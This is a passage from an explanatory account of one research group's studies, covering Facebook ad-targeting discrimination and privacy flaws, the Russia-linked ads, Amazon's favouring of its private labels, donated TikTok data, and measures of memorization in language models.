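The disparity is this ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger. Suppose a job would interest 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the advertiser selects 200 of the women and 400 of the men. The ratio for women is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the disparity is 2. Speicher and colleagues suggest a limit of 1.25, which is 1/0.8 and so matches the 80% rule. Because the measure counts only people the advertisement would interest, an advertisement for men's clothes can go mostly to men without exceeding the limit.

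Facebook offered three ways to choose an audience, and the team tested each with public voter records from North Carolina, which include voters' race. The traditional way was to pick from more than 1,100 standard attributes for US users, plus hundreds of thousands of interests that advertisers could search for. Black voters were 7.06 times as likely as other voters to have the attribute "African American affinity", and 6.44 times as likely to have "very liberal" politics. An advertiser who could no longer use the first attribute could get a similar effect with the second. Some searchable interests were also proxies for race, such as BlackNews.com, where 89% of the audience had African American affinity, compared with 16% of US users. Facebook's tool for suggesting related interests made proxies easy to find. The researchers started from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, and in six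 suggestions reached "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

Advertisers could also upload a list of names, phone numbers or email addresses to create a "custom audience" of the matching Facebook accounts. The team uploaded nine lists of 10,000 voters, each chosen by sex, race or age, and Facebook could reach between 57% and 71% of the people on each. Facebook classified 91.4% of the reachable people on the women's list as women, and 82.5% of those on the list of Black voters as having African American affinity. The match was only 28.8% for Asian voters, but they made up 1% of the voter file. Some of the mismatches may come from Facebook's label, since ethnic affinity is not the same as race.

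A look-alike audience begins with such a list and adds users whom Facebook considers similar. The team used four lists of 10,000 voters, one each for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white voters. From each list, Facebook built five audiences of about 4.2 million people, in decreasing order of similarity. Of the 20 audiences, only the closest match to the white voters had a disparity below 1.25.

Speicher and colleagues placed no advertisements in these tests, so the results show what an advertiser could do, not how often advertisers did it. They also assumed that the relevant audience has the same make-up as the population, which would be wrong for many specialised jobs. Their case against attribute bans does not depend on that assumption, because an advertiser who uploads a list need not select any attribute.

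### What Facebook told its users

Someone who sees an advertisement cannot tell who else the advertiser selected, or on what grounds. Facebook had introduced a "Why am I seeing this?" button for advertisements and a page listing the attributes it had inferred about each user. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested both in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*.

Thirty-five colleagues and relatives installed a browser extension that recorded 26,173 advertisements with their explanations. To compare explanations with what an advertiser had requested, the researchers ran 135 campaigns of their own, aimed at people who had the extension. The campaigns promoted holidays in places such as Saarbrücken and Nice, and 96 of them reached at least one of these users.

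No explanation named more than one attribute, even when the researchers had required two or three. When the attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, all 52 explanations named the one that more Facebook users shared. An advertiser selecting people by a rare and sensitive interest could therefore probably hide it by adding a requirement that almost everyone meets, such as using Facebook on a mobile device. In 65 campaigns for which the researchers had specified no location, Facebook still told users that the researchers might have wanted to reach people living in or near the user's location.

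The page of inferred attributes omitted everything from data brokers, companies that collect information such as people's incomes and purchases. Brokers supplied about 45% of the standard attributes for US users. Facebook said it deliberately left these attributes out because it had not collected the data.

A sample of 35 acquaintances cannot show how often explanations mislead Facebook users in general, but it can show that the explanations were incomplete, because that requires only one counterexample. According to Quartz, Facebook said it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews advertisements before publication. This review may stop some of them, but it does not tell users why they were selected. Andreou and colleagues released a tool, AdAnalyst, which keeps a history of the advertisements a user has received and combines data from many users.

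### Personal data in audience sizes

Custom audiences created a privacy problem too. Before advertisers had paid for anything, Facebook gave them a rounded count of the people in an audience. *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting* (PII stands for personally identifiable information), by Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, showed that rounding did not protect individuals. If an audience was just below the size at which the rounded figure went up, adding one more person revealed whether Facebook counted that person. Facebook also counted two entries only once if they belonged to the same account. By combining these two facts, an attacker could work out whether a phone number and an email address belonged to the same user, without the victim being able to notice.

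The researchers tried this on volunteers and recovered the phone numbers of 11 of 14 people in Boston and all eight in France, each in under 20 minutes, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Flaw Could Have Exposed Users’ Personal Info to Advertisers*. Of the other three in Boston, one had never given Facebook a number and two had given several.

They reported the flaw at the end of May 2017, with help from staff at CNIL, the French data-protection authority. Facebook fixed it on 22 December, according to the security company Sophos, and paid a bounty of $5,000. Venkatadri and colleagues had suggested counting entries separately when they contained different kinds of information, which would make some estimates slightly too high. Facebook went further and stopped giving estimates for audiences that mixed different kinds of information.

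In March 2018 the team reported another weakness, which let an advertiser infer attributes such as a person's gender from changes in Facebook's audience reach estimates. Facebook then suspended the estimates for every campaign that used a custom audience (MarTech, *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences*). The company said it had found no evidence of abuse, though MarTech doubted that it would be able to tell. Venkatadri and Mislove later studied, without Gummadi, where Facebook got the personal information it used for targeting (Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues, 2019, *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook’s targeted advertising*).

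### The Russia-linked advertisements

The 2018 papers showed how an advertiser might misuse Facebook's tools. In May 2018, Democrats on the US House intelligence committee published 3,517 Facebook advertisements from 2015 to 2017 by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. The release included the advertisements' costs, clicks and targeting instructions, which let the group study an actual case of misuse. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans had seen at least one of the advertisements, according to *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016* (2020).

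In *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads*, Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues (2018) focused on 485 advertisements that ran before the 2016 election and ranked high on cost, views, clicks or click rate. They showed the advertisements to 2,886 Americans in three surveys, which asked whether people would report the advertisement, whether they approved of it and whether it made false claims. For each advertisement, the team divided the gap between liberals' and conservatives' average answers by the largest gap possible. If liberals averaged +1 and conservatives −1 on an approval scale from −2 to +2, the score would be 2/4 = 0.5. The mean score was 0.34 for approval, 0.24 for reporting and 0.17 for false claims. About a fifth of the advertisements scored above 0.5.

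To find out whom the agency had targeted, the researchers entered its targeting instructions into Facebook's advertising interface and checked the make-up of each audience, without running any advertisements. About 70% of the agency's advertisements had an audience with a higher share of African Americans than Facebook's US users as a whole, and 82% had an audience that was more liberal than those users. About 64% combined at least three attributes that Facebook's suggestion tool lists as related, which fits Speicher and colleagues' warning about that tool.

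Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the agency targeted people who were more likely to believe and approve of the advertisements and less likely to report them. The evidence is strongest for approval. The larger a political group's share of an audience, the more its members in the survey approved, with correlations of 0.41 for liberals and 0.32 for conservatives. For reporting, the correlations were only −0.17 and −0.15, so targeting accounts for 2–3% of the variation. The conclusion about belief has little support, because there was no significant correlation for false claims. The survey respondents were also not the people who had received the advertisements.

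The agency's advertisements had an average click rate of 10.8%, against an industry figure of 0.9% for Facebook. Ribeiro and colleagues left out advertisements with no clicks, views or cost, but that does not explain the difference, since average clicks divided by average views for the full set still gives 9.2%. They attribute the high rate to efficient targeting. However, the industry figure covers businesses such as shops and gyms, while 84% of the agency's advertisements led to Facebook pages, often about race or policing. People may be more likely to click on such advertisements regardless of targeting.

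### Changes on the platforms and in the rules

The grant's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, states that the group's studies "directly led to changes" in how some widely used advertising platforms operate. The privacy changes are well documented. Facebook confirmed both the December 2017 fix and the March 2018 suspension, and thanked the researchers each time. But both came before July 2018, so they resulted from the group's earlier work, not from ERC-funded research.

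The claim is harder to establish for discrimination. In April 2018 Facebook removed some potentially sensitive categories from its exclusion options. The Center for Democracy & Technology mentioned this in comments to the US Federal Trade Commission, which also cited the paper by Speicher and colleagues (CDT, 2018). Venkatadri and colleagues presented the privacy flaw at the commission's PrivacyCon conference. This is evidence that the research received attention, but Facebook had other reasons to act. ProPublica had been publishing on discriminatory advertisements since 2016, and the company was already facing a civil rights lawsuit.

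Litigation produced the larger changes in the United States, although Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services some immunity for what others publish through them. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018) examines this complication. In a settlement with civil rights groups in March 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age, gender or postcode. In June 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements, agreeing to drop a look-alike tool and to reduce differences in sex and race between the audience an advertiser selects and the people who see the advertisement. The 2022 settlement moved towards judging outcomes, as Speicher and colleagues had recommended, but it was due to run only until June 2026.

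The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The law's list of sensitive data does not include sex or age. Because the ban concerns the data used for profiling, it is less clear how far it covers an apparently neutral interest that serves as a proxy for a sensitive trait.

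### Amazon's own products

Amazon sells its own private labels, such as AmazonBasics, in the marketplace it runs, where they compete with other brands for space on the same pages. Abhijnan Chakraborty, a postdoc in Gummadi's group who later joined IIT Delhi, studied this conflict of interest with Abhisek Dash and others at IIT Kharagpur. In *When the Umpire is also a Player*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) asked whether Amazon's sponsored recommendations favoured its private labels.

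The team crawled Amazon's Indian site, following recommendations from product to product until no new products appeared. The crawl found 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. Each product page had one list of products other customers had viewed and another of sponsored products. The researchers turned each type of list into a network, linking product A to product B if A's page recommended B, much as the group had once mapped links between Flickr users. They treated the network based on what customers had viewed as the unbiased baseline.

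One of their four measures was a product's indegree, the number of pages recommending it. For another, the team simulated a shopper who follows recommendations, favours those near the front of the list and sometimes jumps to a popular product. They defined a product's exposure as its share of the shopper's visits, and called it over-exposed if its share in the sponsored network was at least 1.2 times its share in the baseline network. A backpack with 1% of visits in the baseline network and 1.3% in the sponsored one would therefore be over-exposed. The remaining measures compared private labels' positions in rankings of the products and their presence in the network's densely linked core.

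All four pointed to more bias towards private labels in the sponsored recommendations. At least 94% of Amazon's products received a sponsored recommendation, while more than half of the other companies' products received none. Private labels made up only 1.5% of the backpacks (roughly 160 products) and 0.3% of the batteries (roughly 16), so the battery result is based on very few products.

One objection is that advertising is supposed to favour whoever pays for it, and many small sellers may never have bought any. Dash and colleagues answer that Amazon runs the advertising auction, may know what its competitors bid and can reserve places for itself. Amazon told the US Congress that it gives up advertising fees when it reserves those places. The crawl could not record bids or payments, so it shows that Amazon promoted its own products heavily on one national site, but not that it rigged the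 auction. The baseline list is also uncertain, because sponsored recommendations change what customers view, which in turn affects that list. If they had already raised the ranking of private labels there, the comparison would understate the bias.

*FairRec* (2020), by Gourab Patro, Arpita Biswas and colleagues including Chakraborty and Gummadi, proposed a way to allocate recommendations on such marketplaces. It guarantees most sellers a minimum exposure, equal to what each would get if the platform divided all recommendation slots evenly and rounded down. It also limits envy among buyers, so that a buyer who prefers someone else's list would stop preferring it if a single product were removed.

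Suppose four buyers each see two of four products, and all of them value A at 10, B at 9, C at 2 and D at 1. Recommending everyone's favourites would show A and B four times each and never show C or D. An even split of the eight places would show each product twice, which the lists AC, AD, BC and BD achieve. The buyer with BD, worth 10, would prefer AC, worth 12, but without A that list is worth only 2. The buyers' total value falls from 76 to 44. This example exaggerates the loss because all the buyers have the same tastes. When tastes differ, a platform can spread exposure with a smaller loss.

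The group also used network measurement to study fairness in blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin. In 2021, Johnnatan Messias and colleagues found that some mining pools, which choose which Bitcoin transactions to process first, had favoured transactions in which they had an interest or for which they had received undisclosed payments. In 2023, they examined the transparency of transaction ordering in Bitcoin and Ethereum.

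### Ten principles and fifty papers

CORDIS lists nearly 50 publications for *Foundations for Fair Social Computing*. Most of those on fairness concern outcomes for groups such as ride-hailing drivers, conference speakers and pupils in unequally funded school districts. Fewer concern procedural fairness, including a 2021 paper with a method for auditing whether a prediction model uses more personal data than it needs. Those on informational fairness include *Treads* (2018), about advertisements designed to increase transparency, and an audit of data brokers through Facebook's advertising platform. The list omits the three Facebook papers from the first half of 2018, although the final report presents similar findings as project results. Several later papers study how neural networks represent their inputs, which the original project summary did not mention.

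In a February 2023 talk, *Foundations for Fair Social Computing*, Gummadi (2023) described the work as "some of our attempts" to measure and reduce unfairness. The final report arranges its results by type of system, such as search, advertising and marketplaces, rather than by principle. The project produced work on all three, but its public record does not show how many of the ten principles it put into practice.

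## Donated TikTok data and memorization in language models, since 2024

In 2009 Twitter lifted its download limits so that Gummadi's group could copy almost everything public on the site. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) note in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* that Twitter and Reddit have since changed their rules in ways that essentially put large datasets out of reach. TikTok poses a further problem because an algorithm selects the videos in its main feed, "For You", separately for each user. A crawler can collect public videos but cannot find out which ones TikTok showed to whom.

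The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and most large platforms provide it as a downloadable file. In a data donation, users request their data and give it to researchers. Savvas Zannettou of TU Delft built a system for this with Gummadi, Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington and others.

### The records of 347 TikTok users

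The system deleted private messages, profile details and IP addresses on the user's device before sending any data. Donors had to share their viewing history, for which they received $5, and could add other types of record, such as likes or searches, usually for $1 each. At least 95% of donors shared each optional type. Some people tried to sell the same history again under another email address, and the team found 31 such duplicates by comparing every pair of donations.

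Zannettou and colleagues recruited 347 people in early 2022 through Twitter and Facebook advertisements. The Facebook advertisements targeted adults in the United States, but about half of the participants lived in Africa, possibly because the payment was worth more there. Nine in ten were 34 or younger. The sample therefore does not represent TikTok's users.

The donated records list 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022. They include each view's start time but not its end time, so the researchers estimated viewing time as the time until the next video started and treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks. By this measure, participants left 55% of videos unfinished. The median participant watched about 90 videos a day, for a total of 27 minutes.

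Users watched an average of 107 videos on their first day and more than 200 a day after 80 days, while the share of videos they finished stayed flat. The average number of accounts they followed grew from 40 to 350 over 120 days, but videos from those accounts remained about a tenth of what they watched. This suggests that TikTok limits the share of such videos regardless of how many accounts a user follows.

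The rise in viewing does not show that the algorithm made people watch more. All the participants were still using TikTok when they donated, so the data exclude anyone who had lost interest and left. Zannettou and colleagues found the same rise when they included only people who had been active for all 120 days. That rules out a change in the make-up of the sample as the cause, but it still leaves out people who quit. The first recorded day also may not always have been a participant's first day on TikTok, since new users would be unlikely to follow 40 accounts already.

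### How much of the feed is personal

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues used the same donations in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) to estimate how many recommendations reflect what TikTok already knows about a user. They took the first 1,000 videos of each of the 220 participants who had watched at least that many. A video counted as "exploiting" known interests if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked among the previous 50, or coming from the same creator as any of those 50. All other videos counted as "exploring".

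Some videos count as exploiting a user's interests by chance, because many videos share popular hashtags. To measure this, the researchers swapped videos between users at random, and about 20% still counted as exploiting. The figure was 31% for five bots that watched, liked and followed at random, and a little over half for the real users. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok exploits users' interests in 30% to 50% of recommendations, where the lower figure comes from subtracting the 20% of chance matches. Subtracting the full 20% gives a slightly low estimate, because chance matches matter only among videos that are not personalised. If 37.5% of videos were personalised and a fifth of the remaining 62.5% matched by chance, the total would be 37.5 + 12.5 = 50%.

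The paper also names liking and following as the main drivers of personalisation. The 40 users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, and 30% of their videos came from accounts they followed. For the 40 users with the least personalised feeds, the figures were 3% and 2%. This comparison is partly circular because likes and follows are among the seven conditions, so a person who likes more videos creates more opportunities for a match even if TikTok ignores likes. An earlier audit by Boeker and Urman provides better support. It used bots and also found that following had the strongest effect.

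TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, and the group tested these explanations much as it had tested Facebook's explanations for advertisements. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou used bots whose behaviour they controlled, so they knew which explanations could be true. Many were generic, such as that a video was popular in the user's country, and others referred to things the bot had never done. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), TikTok attached "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. Solarova and colleagues point out that this is a problem for the yearly audits that EU law requires of large platforms, if auditors rely on the platforms' own statements.

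### How quickly the findings date

In January and February 2025, a team at the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava tried to repeat the bot audits by Boeker and Urman and by Vombatkere and colleagues. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes about nine person-months of work. The link to Vombatkere's code no longer worked, and TikTok's pages had changed so much that the team had to write new software. About a quarter of the items in the feed were now advertisements. TikTok banned five of the bots during the study and 15 more afterwards.

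The results had changed too. Watching a video for longer now had the strongest effect on later recommendations, ahead of following. But when Mosnar and colleagues requested the bots' data under the GDPR, the viewing histories were nearly complete, while likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, but not for those used through the mobile app. TikTok may therefore have ignored the bots' likes and follows, in which case the experiment is weak evidence of how much following affects recommendations. The team also found that users in different countries had very different feeds when it compared all the hashtags of two videos, but fairly similar feeds when one matching hashtag was enough.

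Mosnar and colleagues did not repeat the analysis of donated data. Donation avoids several of the problems they found, since donors are real people who behave naturally and mostly use the app. Each donation also covers many months, which lets researchers follow changes over time. But the findings still become outdated. The 30–50% estimate describes TikTok before March 2022, and a new estimate would need new donors. Even in 2022, Zannettou and colleagues could not retrieve details for 17% of the videos, because they had been deleted or made private. Researchers also cannot control what donors do, so they cannot isolate the effect of a single like.

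More recent audits have mostly returned to bots. Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (*ClipMind*, 2025) studied feeds about war and mental health and found no sign that TikTok led users to increasingly extreme material. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts on which a language model chose what to watch and like. On polarising topics, the feeds generally reinforced the stance each account had shown. For US politics they also drifted towards left-leaning videos, whereas several earlier studies had found a push to the right. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), among them Gummadi's former student Mislove, report in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to remove a topic. When accounts stopped doing this, the topic took over many of their feeds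 again.

### What the platforms leave out

Donated data can only be as good as the files that platforms supply. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) checked the files from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Gummadi and Zannettou are among the authors, so this is not an outside review of the method. However, they have an interest in donation working, which makes the faults they report more credible.

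The researchers ran bots on each platform in late 2024, logged everything the bots did, and compared the logs with the files the companies sent. They also collected files from volunteers in eight countries.

| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing history covers | About 180 or 455 days | One or two weeks | The account's lifetime |
| Main gap | Does not mark advertisements | Omits videos watched in the Reels feed | Likes appear only in Google's separate file |

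A study like the one by Zannettou and colleagues would be impossible on Instagram unless donors requested their data every week or two. On TikTok, two people in the same country could receive histories of very different lengths, and researchers who did not notice might assume the person with the shorter history was a newer user. Because TikTok's file does not mark advertisements, researchers may count paid videos as recommendations. None of the three companies stated in its files why it collected the data, how long it would keep them or who else received them, though the GDPR requires companies to disclose all of this.

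TikTok's files were otherwise the most reliable, with every view and like by the bots in the right place. That is hard to reconcile with the missing likes that Mosnar and colleagues found only weeks later, also through the website. TikTok may have changed its system in between or treated the two sets of bots differently. Either way, researchers need to check the files again for each new study.

Abhisek Dash and Sepehr Mousavi were among the MPI-SWS researchers who wrote the access study. Dash had earlier led the Amazon study from IIT Kharagpur. Others at the institute now work with Gummadi on language models. Bishwamittra Ghosh, Soumi Das, Qinyuan Wu and Mohammad Aflah Khan wrote a 2025 paper on memorization with Gummadi and Deepak Garg of MPI-SWS and Evimaria Terzi of Boston University.

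### Three definitions of memorization

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. If it can reproduce a passage from that text, it may expose private information or copyrighted work. But a model can count correctly from 1 to 1,000 without having memorized a page of numbers. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models*, compare three ways to distinguish memorizing a text from learning its pattern. All three use the loss, which is low when the model predicts a passage well.

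In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train one model on a text containing the sentence "The library is open on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday" and a second model on the same text without it. Each model goes through its text many times.

| | Earlier pass | Later pass |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the model trained with the sentence | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Loss of the model trained without it | 0.25 | 0.30 |
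| Lowest loss of the second model in any pass | 0.12 | 0.12 |

- **Recollection-based memorization** requires only that the first model's loss fall below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the sentence counts as memorized in both passes.
- **Counterfactual memorization** compares the two models in the same pass. The score is the difference between their losses divided by the second model's loss, so it is (0.25 − 0.15)/0.25 = 0.4 at first and 0.8 later.
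- **Contextual memorization**, the paper's own proposal, compares the first model with the best the second ever achieved. In the earlier pass 0.15 is not below 0.12, so the sentence does not count as memorized. Later the score is (0.12 − 0.06)/0.12 = 0.5.

The contextual measure makes full allowance for what the second model can infer from the order of the weekdays, so it is never higher than the counterfactual score. Both measures require training another model without the passage, which takes a lot of compute.

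Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures on 18 models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They used artificial languages generated from formal grammars, which could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. In one test with three strings, the recollection measure marked the most frequent string as memorized first and the rarest last, while the other two measures reversed the order. More training data increased memorization according to the recollection measure and decreased it according to the other two. By the time a model had learned a language as well as it could, it had always memorized some strings, and the researchers conclude that learning without memorization is infeasible. The experiments support this for models trained repeatedly on the same text, but they are weaker evidence about commercial models trained on very large collections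 of ordinary writing.

### Whether the privacy threat is exaggerated

The paper also claims that current estimates of memorization are "greatly exaggerated". To support this, the researchers took 10,000 strings that earlier work had listed as memorized by Pythia, an open model with one billion parameters. Retraining Pythia without each string would have cost too much, so they instead used OLMo, a model of the same size trained on a different dataset. If OLMo could complete a string as well as Pythia could, Pythia had probably not needed to memorize it.

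OLMo matched or beat Pythia on 38.52% of the strings. It completed 52.39% with at least 90% accuracy, but these can include strings on which Pythia did better. The paper concludes that "most" of the strings were not contextually memorized, but only 38.52% meet its stated test for this. Even that figure may be too high, because Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not ensure the two datasets were separate, and OLMo could also have memorized shared text such as software licences.

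They also write, based on representative examples, that the strings contain no sensitive personal information. One example is a licence notice with a programmer's name and email address, though the programmer had published it. A random sample of memorized strings will consist mostly of lists, code and boilerplate. The privacy risk comes from the rare strings that contain somebody's address or medical history, and a low average doesn't rule those out.

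Other work also supports the criticism of fixed thresholds. The workshop paper *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* also found that arbitrary settings strongly affect reported rates. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, including Khan, 2025) separates the recitation of often-repeated text from the reconstruction of predictable text.

### Hubble

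A few months later, Khan and Gummadi helped to produce the models in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which make such comparisons much easier. The team, which included Robin Jia, was based mainly at the University of Southern California. They trained eight core models in matched pairs, with one or eight billion parameters and on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with additions, so the first shows what a model can predict without having seen the additions.

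The additions imitate three risks. For copyright, the team inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, along with one of two paraphrases of the same statement. For privacy, it used invented biographies, court cases and chats, and for test contamination, it used questions from standard benchmarks. The team randomly assigned how often each item appeared, from zero to 256 times. This separates the effect of a sentence's frequency from that of its simplicity, which earlier studies of large models could not do. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

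An attacker who already knew most facts about a person could infer a missing one from the larger model (trained on 100 billion tokens) with close to 100% accuracy if the person's biography had appeared 16 times in the training data. Accuracy dropped sharply if the attacker knew only the name. Rewording the biographies did not prevent this. Some of the details, such as long identification codes, cannot be guessed from context, so their recovery would count as memorization under any of the three definitions. Hubble therefore qualifies the earlier claim of exaggeration, since many reported cases may be harmless but models do retain personal facts that appear repeatedly in their training data.

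The measure also affected whether copyrighted text counted as memorized. When Wikipedia passages appeared four times in the training data, the larger model's loss showed memorization, but a test for verbatim reproduction found none until the passages appeared 16 times.

Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger training corpus and placing it early in training. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion with the same insertions. In six further models, text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had left no trace by the end, whereas text in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout.

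Diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus and placing it early are both harder to do outside the experiment. The number of copies stayed fixed as the corpus grew, but a company that gathers five times as much web text will probably also gather more copies of the same personal details. Larger models also memorized text after fewer repetitions, which works against dilution when companies increase model size and corpus size together. Placing sensitive text early requires finding it first, and a developer who can find private data could delete it instead. The advice is more useful for books and articles that a developer wants the model to learn from but not reproduce verbatim.

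The two papers differ on removing duplicate text before training, another common precaution. *Hubble* treats deduplication as good practice that dilution can complement. Ghosh and colleagues warn that it distorts the language a model learns and may give a false sense of privacy, because researchers have judged its success by the recollection measure.
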